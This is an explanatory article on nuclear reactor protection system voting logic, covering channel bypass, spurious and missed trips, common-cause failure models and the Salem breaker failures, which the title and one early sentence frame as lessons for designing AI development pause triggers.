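# Two-out-of-four voting in reactor protection systems, channel bypass during testing, and what an AI pause trigger would need

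## How a reactor protection system turns measurements into a shutdown

A reactor protection system automatically shuts down a nuclear reactor when measurements of the plant cross set limits. The measurements include pressure, temperature, coolant flow and the number of neutrons in the core. When enough of them show that a limit has been crossed, the system cuts the electric power that holds up the control rods. The rods then drop into the core and absorb neutrons, which stops the chain reaction. Engineers call this rapid shutdown a reactor trip, or scram. Operators can also trip the reactor by hand from the control room.

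Instruments fail, so most limits have several instruments behind them and a rule for how many must agree. Engineers call this rule the coincidence logic, or the vote. In many functions, four instruments measure the same thing and any two can cause a trip. Engineers write this as 2oo4, for "two out of four"; 2oo3 and 1oo2 read the same way. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Energy Activist Toolkit #11* gives two reasons for having several instruments: staff can test the system while the reactor runs, and one broken sensor does not shut down a healthy plant. An AI pause trigger is a rule, agreed in advance, under which stated measurements of AI progress start a pause in development. Its designers would also have to turn several fallible measurements into one decision.

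### One signal, from the sensor to the control rods

One example is rising pressure in a four-loop pressurized water reactor designed by Westinghouse, the American manufacturer. The reactor keeps its cooling water under enough pressure to stay liquid far above the usual boiling point, and four loops of pipe carry that water from the core to four steam generators and back. A tank of water and steam, called the pressurizer, controls the pressure, which is normally 2,235 psig (pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure), or roughly 150 atmospheres.

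Ordinary pressure controls respond before the protection system when that figure climbs. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, describes the sequence in the pressure-control section of its training manual, the *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. Electric heaters in the pressurizer cut back. At about 2,260 psig, valves begin to spray cooler water into the steam to condense some of it, and by 2,310 they are fully open. At 2,335, two relief valves let steam out. If the pressure still reaches 2,385, the reactor trips. If the trip doesn't hold the pressure, three spring-loaded safety valves open by themselves.

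Four transmitters measure the pressure. Each starts a channel, the complete path from a sensor to a yes-or-no signal that the limit has been crossed. *Reliability Study* (Eide, Beck and colleagues, 1998), an analysis for the NRC of twelve years of Westinghouse operating records, describes the steps that follow. A processing module converts the transmitter's signal and passes it to a bistable, an electronic switch with two states. The bistable compares the signal with the setpoint, the value at which the channel calls for a trip (here 2,385 psig). Its output stays on while the pressure is below the setpoint and goes to zero when the pressure reaches it.

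From that point on, the system does not use the pressure value itself, so a channel reading 2,386 psig counts the same as one reading 2,500 psig.

Each of the four channels has its own power source, cable route, passage through the containment wall and equipment rack, according to the protection-system section of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual*. The same transmitters also feed the ordinary pressure controls, but through isolation amplifiers, which stop a short circuit on the control side from reaching the protection side. An operator can change the target pressure for the heaters and sprays without changing the bistable setpoints. Much of this separation serves the single-failure criterion, the rule that no single failure may stop the system from doing its job.

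Every bistable feeds two logic trains, A and B. These are identical sets of counting circuits, electrically and physically separate, and each has one relay for each bistable. If one pressure channel trips, one relay drops out in each train, but current still flows to the breakers and the reactor keeps running. If a second channel then trips, the circuit board that does the counting in each train (the "universal card") detects two trips out of four and sends a trip signal.

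Older plants do the counting with relay contacts alone, wired so that any two open channels break the circuit. A four-loop plant needs about 750 relays and 4,000 contacts for this, which fill fourteen cabinets, compared with six for the solid-state version. When Eide and colleagues wrote, roughly 70 percent of Westinghouse protection systems had the solid-state logic.

Each train then sends its trip signal to its own undervoltage driver card. The card controls a reactor trip breaker, a heavy switch in the line that powers the rod drives. Train A opens breaker A and train B opens breaker B. The two breakers are in series, so opening either one cuts the power. The drive mechanisms then release the control rods, and some 40 to 60 clusters fall into the core.

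The signal passes through two votes in sequence. Each train takes its own 2oo4 vote among the channels, and the two trains' outputs are then combined in a 1oo2 vote. The four separate paths at the sensors have narrowed to two by the time the signal reaches the driver cards and breakers, so the number of channels mostly describes the redundancy in the first half of the route.

### Why a loss of power trips the reactor

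Along this route, a loss of voltage signals a trip. In the solid-state design, a healthy bistable puts out 128 volts and a tripped one puts out none. An energized undervoltage coil holds each trip breaker closed, and the breaker springs open when the coil loses power. A cut wire or a failed power supply therefore has the same effect as a real trip signal. A pressure channel that loses power counts as one vote for a trip, so only one more channel has to trip to shut the reactor down. If a breaker's coil loses power, the breaker opens and the reactor shuts down at once.

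Designers chose this arrangement because loss of input power is, according to the NRC, the most likely way for the system to fail, and because federal rules require something similar. Criterion 23 in *Appendix A to Part 50—General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants* requires a protection system to "fail into a safe state or into a state demonstrated to be acceptable" if it is disconnected, loses electric power or compressed air, or is exposed to conditions such as fire, steam, extreme cold or radiation. That text was in force in late August 2026, but the NRC is rewriting much of its licensing framework. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reported that the agency's July proposal includes changes to Part 50 and that the agency hopes to finish around the turn of the year.

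The second half of the quoted wording matters because some safety equipment needs power to work. The same logic trains also start emergency pumps and move valves after an accident, and they must energize relays to do so.

Fail-safe design protects only against failures that remove power. If a transmitter sticks at a normal reading, its bistable stays energized and its vote stays at "no trip" regardless of the actual pressure. Cutting the power also doesn't help if the part that should respond is jammed. In 1983, the undervoltage coils at Unit 1 of the Salem plant in New Jersey failed to open the trip breakers. Eide and colleagues treat this as a common-cause failure, in which two or more similar parts fail at about the same time from a shared cause.

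Each breaker had a second coil, the shunt trip coil, which opens the breaker when current flows through it. Before Salem, only the operators' manual switches could energize that coil. Afterwards, the industry connected the automatic trip signal to it as well, so the signal now removes power from the first coil and applies power to the second. Either coil can open the breaker.

### How the vote differs from one function to another

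High pressure is one of sixteen trip functions that Eide and colleagues list for a representative four-loop plant. The table below gives nine of them, with their votes. The setpoints come from an older edition of the NRC's *Westinghouse Technology Systems Manual* and vary somewhat between plants. Neutron flux, in the first four rows, is the flow of neutrons from the core, used to measure reactor power.

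| Trip function | Vote | Setpoint | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| High neutron flux, source range | 1oo2 | 100,000 counts per second | Stop an accidental power rise before or just after startup |
| High neutron flux, intermediate range | 1oo2 | Current equal to 25% power | Stop an accidental power rise at low power |
| High neutron flux, power range, low setting | 2oo4 | 25% power | Stop an accidental power rise during startup |
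| High neutron flux, power range, high setting | 2oo4 | 109% power | Limit maximum power |
| Overpower ΔT (temperature rise across the core) | 2oo4 | Recalculated continuously | Limit the power density in the fuel |
| Low pressurizer pressure | 2oo4 | 1,865 psig | Prevent steam from blanketing the fuel rods |
| High pressurizer pressure | 2oo4 | 2,385 psig | Protect the coolant piping and vessel |
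| High pressurizer water level | 2oo3 | 92% | Keep the pressurizer from filling with water |
| Turbine trip | 2oo3 on low oil pressure, or 4oo4 on shut stop valves | 45 psig oil pressure | Stop making heat when the turbine stops taking steam |

Four channels with a vote of two is the most common arrangement here, but it is far from universal. Pressurizer level has three channels. There are only two source-range detectors, which cover the lowest power levels, and either can trip the reactor alone, so a single faulty detector can cause a needless shutdown. This risk is brief because operators can switch off the source-range trip once the intermediate-range detectors register enough flux to take over. The position of the turbine stop valves counts as evidence that the turbine has tripped only when all four are shut.

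The voting logic can differ from plant to plant even for the same function. For loss of voltage to the main coolant pumps, Eide and colleagues list the voting logic as two of four electrical buses. The NRC training text describes a plant with two buses, where at least one of the two sensors on each bus must detect the low voltage.

The functions overlap on purpose. If control rods begin to withdraw by mistake while the plant is at power, the overpower ΔT and high-pressure functions should both respond. Eide and colleagues note that, in general, at least three measured quantities can start a trip for any kind of upset that needs one. A fault confined to the pressure channels would therefore usually leave other ways to shut down, but a fault in both driver cards or both breakers would not, because every automatic trip passes through them.

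Blocking means switching off a whole trip function when the plant has moved past the conditions it covers, as with the source-range trip. The equipment restores a blocked trip automatically when those conditions return. The high-pressure trip has no block. Blocking differs from taking a single channel out of the vote, which staff do for tests and repairs.

### Missed trips, spurious trips and channels under test

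A vote can result in two kinds of error, a missed trip or a spurious trip. A demand occurs when plant conditions require a trip. A missed trip occurs when a demand brings no automatic trip, and a spurious trip is a trip without a demand. The unavailability of a channel or a whole system is the probability that it fails to act when a demand occurs.

Missed trips are very rare. Eide and colleagues found no complete failure of the system in 1,845 unplanned trips at US Westinghouse plants from 1984 through 1995. The count includes every unplanned trip at power, whether or not it was needed. They started with the year after Salem to measure how the system performed once plants had dealt with the breaker problem.

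A missed trip can lead to serious core damage, but the risk stays low because missed trips are rare. In risk studies cited by the NRC, the protection system accounts for 6.3 percent of core-damage risk at the Surry plant in Virginia and 1.3 percent at Sequoyah in Tennessee. The studies also give a "risk achievement factor", the number by which the risk would multiply if the system were certain to fail, of 1,300 for Surry and 450 for Sequoyah.

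Eide and colleagues class a breaker that opens for no reason as a fail-safe event and leave such events out of their estimates. But a spurious trip still interrupts electricity production, and it can add safety risk because a trip does more than drop the rods. In the plant that the older NRC text describes, an open trip breaker also trips the turbine. Once the coolant has cooled below 564°F, the open breaker also shuts off the main supply of feedwater, the water that the steam generators boil to carry heat away. The fuel goes on giving off heat from radioactive decay. Within moments the plant has lost the usual destination for its steam and may soon lose its usual supply of water, so other valves and pumps must take over and work properly. This reasoning from the plant's design doesn't establish how large the added risk is, but it explains why safety engineers, as well as the owners, want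 few spurious trips.

Both kinds of error also matter when staff test the equipment. Staff often carry out surveillance tests, which are scheduled checks that a channel still works, while the reactor is running. The channel cannot vote normally during the test, so staff must either bypass it or place it in trip. Bypassing the channel withholds its vote, so a 2oo4 function becomes 2oo3 among the remaining channels. Placing it in trip fixes its vote at "trip", so any one of the other three can shut the reactor down.

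## Choosing the number of channels and the vote

A designer has to decide how many channels to build and how many must agree to cause a trip. Two kinds of channel fault affect the choice. A channel can get stuck and never call for a trip, or it can send a false signal, which is noticed at once, and call for a trip when nothing is wrong. Refineries and chemical plants use similar votes in their shutdown systems. Kenexis' *Comparison of Voting Arrangements in SIS*, a note on safety instrumented systems, works through the simpler arrangements and calls a stuck channel a dangerous failure because the fault stays hidden until the channel is needed.

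A reactor designer also has to ask what is left of the vote when staff take one channel out for a test.

### From one channel to four

If a single channel (1oo1) sticks, the reactor does not trip, and if it sends a false signal, the reactor shuts down. While staff bypass the channel for a test, nothing monitors that measurement. Kenexis still recommends a single device wherever both kinds of fault are rare enough, because it is the cheapest arrangement and the easiest to maintain.

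Suppose the designer adds a second channel and lets either one trip the reactor (1oo2). Like the two trip breakers, the channels then act as two switches in series. A stuck channel no longer blocks the trip, because the other can still act. But either channel can also cause a spurious trip, so spurious trips happen twice as often. Bypassing one channel leaves 1oo1.

The designer could instead require both channels to agree (2oo2), which puts the two switches in parallel. A single false signal then no longer causes a trip, but either channel can block a trip by sticking, which makes a missed trip nearly twice as likely as with a single channel. Bypassing one channel disables the function, since the other cannot supply two votes.

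With a third channel and a 2oo3 vote, no single channel failure can block a trip or cause one. If channel A is stuck and can't signal a trip, channels B and C can still trip the reactor. If A sends a false trip signal, the reactor keeps running unless B or C also signals a trip.

When staff bypass channel A for a test, only B and C can vote, and both must agree, so the function becomes two-out-of-two (2oo2). If B is stuck, C cannot trip the reactor alone, so one failure during the test is enough to block a trip. One false signal still can't cause a trip.

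In a 2oo4 system, bypassing channel A leaves B, C and D as a 2oo3 vote. If B fails to send a trip signal when it should, C and D can still trip the reactor. If B sends a false signal, the reactor doesn't trip unless C or D also signals. The 2oo4 vote therefore tolerates either kind of failure in one channel while another is bypassed.

The wiring in plants designed by Combustion Engineering, another American manufacturer, follows this reasoning closely. The NRC's *Reactor Protective System (RPS) Instrumentation*, which explains those plants' standard operating requirements, describes six logic circuits, one for each pair of channels: AB, AC, AD, BC, BD and CD. Each circuit checks whether both of its channels have tripped on the same measurement, and any one of the six can shut down the reactor. Bypassing channel A shorts out its contacts in the three circuits that include it. The other three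 circuits, BC, BD and CD, form a 2oo3 vote among the remaining channels.

A system needs at least four channels to tolerate one false signal and still trip when one channel is bypassed and another is stuck. Suppose any *k* of *n* channels can cause a trip. Tolerating one false signal requires *k* to be at least 2. With one channel bypassed and another stuck, *n* − 2 channels can still vote, and that number must be at least *k*. The smallest solution is *k* = 2 and *n* = 4. A 3oo4 vote doesn't qualify, because bypassing one channel leaves three that must all agree, so one stuck channel would prevent a trip. Both 2oo5 and 3oo5 qualify but need an extra channel.

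### The odds for independent channels

Counting failures shows which voting schemes can tolerate them, but not how often several failures coincide. That depends on *q*, the chance that a channel fails to respond to a demand. The calculation assumes that channels fail independently, so a fault in one doesn't change the chance of a fault in another.

A 2oo3 vote misses a trip when at least two of its three channels fail. There are three possible pairs, and the chance that a given pair fails while the third channel works is *q*²(1 − *q*). The chance that all three fail is *q*³. The total is

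3*q*²(1 − *q*) + *q*³ = 3*q*² − 2*q*³.

A 2oo4 vote misses a trip only when at least three of its four channels fail. There are four ways to choose three channels, so the same reasoning gives

4*q*³(1 − *q*) + *q*⁴ = 4*q*³ − 3*q*⁴.

Spurious trips depend on two other quantities, the number of false signals a channel sends in a year (*λ*) and the time each one lasts before it clears or someone corrects it (*τ*). In a one-out-of-*n* vote, every false signal trips the reactor, so spurious trips occur at a rate of *nλ*.

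When two channels must agree, a spurious trip occurs only if a second false signal arrives while the first is still present. The three channels of a 2oo3 vote send false signals at a combined rate of 3*λ*. While one of these lasts, each of the other two channels has a chance of about *λτ* of sending its own. The spurious trip rate is therefore about 3*λ* × 2*λτ*, or 6*λ*²*τ*. With four channels, it is 4*λ* × 3*λτ*, or 12*λ*²*τ*. These approximations hold when *λτ* is small, meaning false signals are rare and short.

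The table below uses invented values of *q* = 0.01, *λ* = 0.1 a year and *τ* = 24 hours to make the comparison concrete. It assumes all channels are in service.

| Vote | Chance of a missed trip per demand | Value | Spurious trips per year | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | *q* | 0.01 | *λ* | 0.1 |
| 1oo2 | *q*² | 1.00 × 10⁻⁴ | 2*λ* | 0.2 |
| 2oo2 | 2*q* − *q*² | 1.99 × 10⁻² | 2*λ*²*τ* | 5.5 × 10⁻⁵ |
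| 2oo3 | 3*q*² − 2*q*³ | 2.98 × 10⁻⁴ | 6*λ*²*τ* | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 1oo4 | *q*⁴ | 1.00 × 10⁻⁸ | 4*λ* | 0.4 |
| 2oo4 | 4*q*³ − 3*q*⁴ | 3.97 × 10⁻⁶ | 12*λ*²*τ* | 3.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| 3oo4 | 6*q*² − 8*q*³ + 3*q*⁴ | 5.92 × 10⁻⁴ | 12*λ*³*τ*² | 9.0 × 10⁻⁸ |

Moving from two-out-of-three (2oo3) to two-out-of-four (2oo4) voting cuts the chance of a missed trip by a factor of 75, from about one in 3,400 demands to one in 252,000. It also doubles the rate of spurious trips, from about one in 6,100 years to one in 3,000, though few owners would notice the increase at rates that low.

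The other two four-channel votes each protect well against only one kind of failure. A 1oo4 vote almost eliminates missed trips, but this one function would shut the plant down unnecessarily every two and a half years, and a plant has many functions. Spurious trips almost disappear with 3oo4, but it misses twice as many real demands as 2oo3, despite the extra channel.

The factor of 75 depends on the invented value of *q*. For small *q* it is roughly 3/(4*q*), so the fourth channel brings the largest relative improvement when the channels are already reliable. If each channel failed on one demand in ten, the improvement would be less than eightfold. The doubling of spurious trips holds for any *λ* and *τ*, but their rate depends on how quickly staff deal with a false signal. If each false signal lasted a month, the 2oo4 vote would produce a spurious trip about once a century, roughly thirty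 times as often as in the table.

Published figures from the process industries show the same ordering, with somewhat higher missed-trip numbers. PTQ (2024), a trade magazine, also uses a single-channel failure chance of 0.01 but reports 0.00013 for 1oo2 and 0.0004 for 2oo3, about a third more than the table. Kenexis's figures are higher by a similar margin than the simple formulas give for its single-device value of 0.033.

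The difference comes from testing. A channel is least likely to be stuck just after a test, and the chance grows until the next one. If staff test all the channels at about the same time, these chances peak together. The average of *q*² between tests is then a third larger than the square of the average *q*, and PTQ's formulas include this. The same effect would double the 2oo4 figure to about 8 × 10⁻⁶, which is still fifty times better than 2oo3.

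The assumption of independence matters far more. In a companion study of General Electric reactors, Eide and colleagues attribute less than 0.1 percent of the protection system's unavailability to combinations of independent failures, and essentially all the rest to failures with a shared cause. The table is useful for comparing votes, but it would be a poor estimate of how often a real system fails.

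### The single-failure criterion

American regulations base redundancy requirements on the number of failures a protection system must withstand, regardless of how probable each failure is. Criterion 21 of the *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, in the Code of Federal Regulations, requires enough redundancy that "no single failure results in loss of the protection function". The system must also keep its required minimum redundancy when any component or channel is removed from service, unless the designer can show in some other way that the system is reliable enough. Staff must be able to test channels independently while the reactor runs.

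A 2oo3 vote meets the first condition when all three channels are working. The second is harder to meet because, with one channel bypassed, a single stuck channel is enough to block the trip. The plant would then need to rely on the exception or handle the channel under test differently. With one channel bypassed, a 2oo4 vote still protects against a single failure without the exception.

Under the Code of Federal Regulations, multiple failures that result from one occurrence count as a "single failure". Two channels that share a power supply can therefore both be lost to a single failure, so the designer has to check what feeds each channel before relying on the number of channels shown on the drawing.

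A 1997 NRC notice describes such a case. A 2oo3 vote sent signals to safety equipment in both trains, but two of its three channels took their power from the same direct-current supply. Losing that supply affected both channels, so a single electrical fault could decide the vote. The circuit for bypassing the resulting signal used the same supply, so operators could not bypass it.

According to the NRC, three channels are enough for Combustion Engineering plants to meet the redundancy and testability requirements of Criterion 21. The fourth lets staff bypass one channel for maintenance or testing and still have at least a 2oo3 vote. With one channel bypassed, no single additional failure in the protection system can cause a spurious trip or prevent a required one. The NRC accepts 2oo3 as the minimum only for plants that have demonstrated enough independence between channels.

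### When a control system uses the same sensor

Besides allowing for testing, a fourth channel helps when protection and control share a sensor, as they do for pressurizer pressure. One fault can then both cause an upset and disable a channel that should respond to it.

Suppose the transmitter guiding the pressure controls starts to read too low. The controls respond as if the pressure had fallen, so they turn up the heaters and keep the sprays shut, and the real pressure rises. The faulty transmitter is also a protection channel, and because it reads low, it will not vote for a high-pressure trip.

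The designer must still allow for an unrelated failure in one of the other channels. With four channels, the faulty transmitter and the unrelated failure leave two working, which is enough for a trip, but with three they would leave only one, and the reactor would not trip on high pressure.

Criterion 24 in the Code of Federal Regulations requires that if a channel serving both control and protection fails, or if staff remove it from service, the remaining system still meets all the reliability, redundancy and independence requirements of a protection system. The criterion also limits connections between the control and protection systems so that they do not significantly impair safety.

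The NRC's *Standard Technical Specifications Westinghouse Plants* (2005) explains the "bases", or reasons, for technical specifications, the operating limits and requirements that go with a plant's license. Three channels with a 2oo3 vote are generally sufficient if only the protection system uses a measurement. If a control system uses it too, four channels with a 2oo4 vote are generally required, because the circuit must withstand a control-input failure that creates a need for protection, together with a single failure in one of the other channels. The NRC traces these requirements to IEEE-279, a 1971 standard from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers. The agency published a newer edition of the bases, *Standard Technical Specifications* (2021), after further changes drawn from operating experience.

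The NRC applies this rule to high neutron flux, among other functions. The power-range detectors also feed the automatic controls for the rods and the water level in the steam generators. A detector that reads too low could cause the controls to withdraw rods when they should not, and its own channel would not signal the rise in power.

Combustion Engineering's plants avoid the problem because, according to the NRC, the measurement channels that feed their protection systems never feed a control function. A faulty protection sensor therefore can't make the control system upset the plant, and the fourth channel can cover for one that is bypassed.

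In a Westinghouse function with a shared sensor, the fourth channel is there to cover a failure of that sensor, so it cannot cover a bypass at the same time. Suppose staff have bypassed one of the four channels, the shared sensor then fails and causes an upset, and one of the other two channels is stuck. Only one working channel is left to vote, and the function needs two votes. If staff had placed the tested channel in trip instead, its fixed vote and the working channel's vote would make two, and the reactor would shut down.

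Other designs stop the bad reading before it reaches the controls. A patent document from the European Patent Office describes a signal selector placed between the protection and control systems. It compares readings from a set of sensors and holds back any that differs from the others by more than twice the sensors' allowable variation. The protection system still can't rely on the faulty sensor's vote, but the control system no longer acts on its reading.

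Boiling water reactors have to deal with the same possibility. *SSES-FSAR*, the safety report for the Susquehanna plant in Pennsylvania, includes in its design bases a control failure that requires a scram and also keeps some protection channels from acting.

### Why some functions keep three channels

Designers can stop at three channels, even though four are much better on paper, because an intact function is required to survive one failure and 2oo3 does that. According to the NRC, if one of the three channels fails without tripping, the other two form a 2oo2 vote. If it fails in the tripped state, they form a 1oo2 vote. The agency still considers the function operable in both cases, even though one more failure could block a trip in the first case or cause one in the second.

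With three channels, staff can also test one by placing it in trip, and either of the other two can then shut down the reactor. The reactor will still shut down when needed if one of those two is stuck, but a false signal from either will also shut it down. This might be reasonable at a plant where false signals are rare or tests are short.

A fourth channel also costs money, because it needs its own separate equipment and staff have to calibrate and test it for the life of the plant. Kenexis ranks 2oo3, which has only three channels, as the most costly and complex of the four arrangements it compares. The overlap between trip functions further weakens the case for a fourth channel.

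The NRC notes specific exceptions to the general rule about shared sensors, so the number of channels in a function doesn't reliably show whether a control system uses the same measurement. A plant reviewer has to check the connections.

### One out of two, taken twice

Older General Electric boiling water reactors have four channels but use a different vote. A boiling water reactor makes steam inside the reactor vessel, and its control rods enter from below. Eide and colleagues describe the arrangement at Peach Bottom Unit 2 in Pennsylvania, the reference plant for their General Electric study.

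Channels A and C feed one trip system, and channels B and D feed the other. Either channel in a pair can trip its system, but both systems must trip to insert the rods. Engineers call this "one out of two, taken twice".

Each control rod has two small pilot valves, one controlled by each of the two trip systems. When both pilot valves lose power, they release the air that holds two larger valves shut. The larger valves then open, and water from a pressurized tank drives the rod up into the core. If only one pilot valve loses power, the rod stays where it is.

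If A and B both detect high pressure, the reactor shuts down. If A and C detect it, only one of the two systems trips, which is called a half trip, and the reactor keeps running. Four of the six possible pairs of channels cause a shutdown, and the other two, AC and BD, do not. With a true 2oo4 vote, all six pairs would cause a shutdown.

With the same invented values, the probability of a missed trip, which requires both channels of one system to fail, is 2*q*² − *q*⁴, or about 2.0 × 10⁻⁴. This is roughly fifty times the figure for 2oo4 and not much better than the figure for 2oo3. Spurious trips, which require a false signal in each system, occur at a rate of about 8*λ*²*τ*, or 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ a year. This is two-thirds of the rate for 2oo4, because only four of the six possible pairs of channels have one channel in each system.

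With all its channels in service, the arrangement tolerates one failure of either kind. But if staff bypass A, the first trip system depends entirely on C, and a stuck C blocks the whole trip. A 2oo4 vote would tolerate a stuck channel during a bypass, but this arrangement does not, because B and D cannot replace A and C.

A later design in the NRC's files has four separate divisions of sensors, each with a matching division that checks whether its measurements have crossed the setpoint. General Electric's older system groups its four channels into two pairs before the final decision. A reviewer therefore needs the wiring diagram as well as the channel count to know which failures a system can tolerate.

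## Checking that the channels do not fail together

The formulas for 2oo3 and 2oo4 assume that channels fail independently, and this is their weakest assumption. American engineers relied on it in the late 1960s, according to Eide and colleagues. Because the design was redundant, they expected a reactor to fail to trip when needed less than once in a million years of operation.

In 1969, the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a federal panel of outside experts, warned that similar parts might fail together. Four years later, the NRC's predecessor agency reviewed 1,627 reactor-years of experience, much of it from naval reactors, and found two failures of the whole system. It estimated that the system would be unavailable on about seven of every 100,000 demands.

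### The beta factor

The simplest way to include shared failures in the arithmetic is the beta factor, *β*, the share of a channel's failures that strike all the channels at once. A channel's failure chance *q* then has two parts: *βq* for shared failures and (1 − *β*)*q* for its own. A 2oo4 vote misses a trip if a shared failure occurs, or if at least three channels happen to fail separately:

*βq* + 4[(1 − *β*)*q*]³ − 3[(1 − *β*)*q*]⁴, approximately.

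With the earlier value of *q* = 0.01 and an illustrative *β* of 5 percent, shared failures alone cause a missed trip on 5 demands in 10,000. With three channels, separate failures add another 2.7 in 10,000, for a total of about 7.7 × 10⁻⁴. With four, they add almost nothing, and the total is about 5.0 × 10⁻⁴. The fourth channel therefore reduces missed trips by a factor of only about 1.5, compared with 75 when the channels were independent.

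| *β* | Missed trips per demand, 2oo3 | Missed trips per demand, 2oo4 | Improvement from the fourth channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 75-fold |
| 0.1% | 3.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 22-fold |
| 1% | 3.9 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 3.8-fold |
| 5% | 7.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 1.5-fold |
| 10% | 1.2 × 10⁻³ | 1.0 × 10⁻³ | 1.2-fold |

If just one channel failure in 2,500 disables all four channels, shared failures cause as many missed trips in a 2oo4 system as all combinations of independent failures do.

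Changing the vote doesn't help much either. With *β* at 5 percent, a 1oo4 vote, which needs only one working channel, still misses about 5 demands in 10,000. The designer can get below that rate only by making the channels more reliable or less alike. The fourth channel remains useful during a bypass, but it adds far less reliability than it would if the channels failed independently.

### Alpha factors

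The beta factor is crude because it assumes that every shared fault disables all the channels. A fault that disables two of four leaves two that can still trip the reactor. The alpha-factor model, which Eide and colleagues use, sorts failure events by the number of channels they disable, and *α*ₖ is the fraction that disable exactly *k*.

Suppose the records for a set of four-channel groups contain 100 failure events. One channel fails in 95 of them, two fail in three, three fail in one, and all four fail in one. That makes 108 channel failures, or 1.08 per event. If *q* is 0.01, an average of 0.04 channels will be in a failed state when a demand occurs, so the chance of a failure event is 0.04/1.08, or about 0.037. Three or more channels fail in 2% of events, so the probability of a missed trip is about 0.02 × 0.037, or 7.4 × 10⁻⁴.

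In general, for *m* channels, the chance of an event that disables exactly *k* of them is

*m* × *q* × *α*ₖ / (*α*₁ + 2*α*₂ + … + *mα*ₘ).

The beta factor gives a higher estimate from the same records. Thirteen of the 108 channel failures occurred together with failures of other channels, so *β* is 12 percent and the estimate is 1.2 × 10⁻³. The difference comes mostly from failures of two channels together, which a 2oo4 vote can tolerate.

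The alpha model needs more data, though, and events that disable three or four channels are rare. Eide and colleagues therefore started from a general estimate, or prior, based on all the shared failures in Westinghouse protection systems, and adjusted it with the record for each kind of part. Where that record contained little data, the prior largely determined the final estimate.

Their figures for the bistables in the high-pressure channels show how much the independent formula can underestimate joint failures. A single bistable fails on about 7.5 demands in 10,000. If the four failed independently, at least three would fail together on fewer than two demands in a billion. When shared causes are included, the estimate is 12 demands in a million, about 7,000 times higher. With one channel bypassed, it rises to 42 in a million.

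### What the plant records showed

Eide and colleagues could have estimated the Westinghouse system's unavailability directly from its 1,845 unplanned trips without a failure, but the result would have been too uncertain to be much use. The usual statistical method, which treats zero failures as half a failure, gives an average of 2.7 × 10⁻⁴, with an uncertainty range from about 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻³.

To study failures in the system's components, engineers with plant operating experience sorted about 15,000 records, checked one another's work and passed it to specialists for a final review. They found 800 to 900 component failures, though for about half of these the records did not establish whether the component had completely lost its safety function. They also found about 170 events with a shared cause. Only about 15 percent of those were actual shared failures; in the rest, components had degraded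 or the link between the failures was uncertain.

The component data went into a fault tree, a diagram that traces a system failure back to the combinations of faults that could cause it. The system failure at the top of this tree is that at least ten of 50 control rods fail to drop fully into the core. That can happen if the rods stick, both trip breakers stay closed, both logic trains fail to send a signal, or at least three of the four channels fail. The tree includes two trip functions, overpower ΔT and high pressurizer pressure, either of which can shut the reactor down.

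If operators do nothing, the resulting mean unavailability is 2.2 × 10⁻⁵, or about one missed trip in 45,000 demands. The 90 percent uncertainty range is 5.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 5.7 × 10⁻⁵. About 95 percent of the mean comes from combinations that include a common-cause failure. The two undervoltage driver cards account for 46.1 percent, and the channel bistables for 11.5 percent.

Both leading contributions depend heavily on the prior. The only recorded event that disabled a whole group of parts occurred in 1989, when maintenance during a shutdown damaged both driver cards at one plant. Staff found the damage before the plant returned to power, so Eide and colleagues left the event out of their main calculation. Including it raises the system's unavailability by 62 percent. The bistable estimate is for the loss of six out of eight, but in the recorded events where bistables actually failed, only two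 failed at a time. The ranking of the weak points therefore seems more useful than the exact percentages.

The NRC published a similar study of Combustion Engineering plants, covering 1984 through 1998 and about 2,400 records. According to its *Combustion Engineering Reactor Protection System Executive Summary* (1998), the mean unavailability for the four groups of designs ranges from 6.5 × 10⁻⁶ to 7.5 × 10⁻⁶ without operator action. Common-cause failures contribute about 99 percent of this unavailability. The main ones involve the trip relays and, in the three groups that have trip breakers, the mechanical parts of those breakers.

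The same summary attributes 80 percent of shared failures across all the manufacturers' designs to normal wear and parts drifting out of specification, 7 percent to design and manufacturing, and 6 percent to human error. Most of these events left the parts degraded but still working. In the Combustion Engineering study, tests and routine plant tours found nearly all the component failures, and real trip demands revealed only two.

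### Most of the risk lies beyond the channels

Eide and colleagues divide the Westinghouse system into four segments. The second column of the table leaves out the possibility that operators trip the reactor by hand, and the third includes it.

| Segment | Unavailability without manual trip | Unavailability with manual trip |
|---|---|---|
| Channels | 5.1 × 10⁻⁶ (23.8%) | 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ (46.9%) |
| Logic trains | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ (63.0%) | 1.3 × 10⁻⁷ (2.4%) |
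| Trip breakers | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ (7.6%) | 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ (29.1%) |
| Control rods | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (5.6%) | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ (21.7%) |
| Whole system | 2.2 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ |

The channels account for less than a quarter of the unavailability in the second column. The universal cards that count the votes are part of the logic trains and contribute 9.7 percent. Shared failures of the driver cards, breakers and rods, which come after the vote, contribute 59 percent. A fifth or sixth pressure channel would not prevent failures of any of these cards, breakers or rods.

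The channels' share is probably too high as well. It fell to about 10 percent when Eide and colleagues added a third trip function to the fault tree.

### The Salem breaker failures

The two breakers at the end of the signal path failed together twice in four days at Salem Unit 1 in February 1983. Both times, the channels detected the problem and the logic sent the trip signal.

*Closeout of IE Bulletin 83-01*, a report on the NRC's follow-up, notes earlier cases in which one of a pair of Westinghouse DB-50 breakers, the same type as Salem's, had failed to open. Dircks (1983), in *Salem Restart Evaluation*, reports two failures at Salem's own second unit. A breaker failed a test in August 1982, and a breaker failed to open during a real trip on January 6, 1983. The other breaker opened during that trip, so the reactor shut down.

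The plant's owner blamed dirt and corrosion in the undervoltage trip attachment, the mechanism that opens the breaker when voltage is lost. Workers supervised by a Westinghouse representative cleaned, lubricated and readjusted the attachments on the failed breaker and on all the Unit 1 trip breakers. But the work orders treated the breakers as unrelated to safety, and the work did not follow Westinghouse's latest recommendations. The plant had never had a preventive maintenance program for the breakers.

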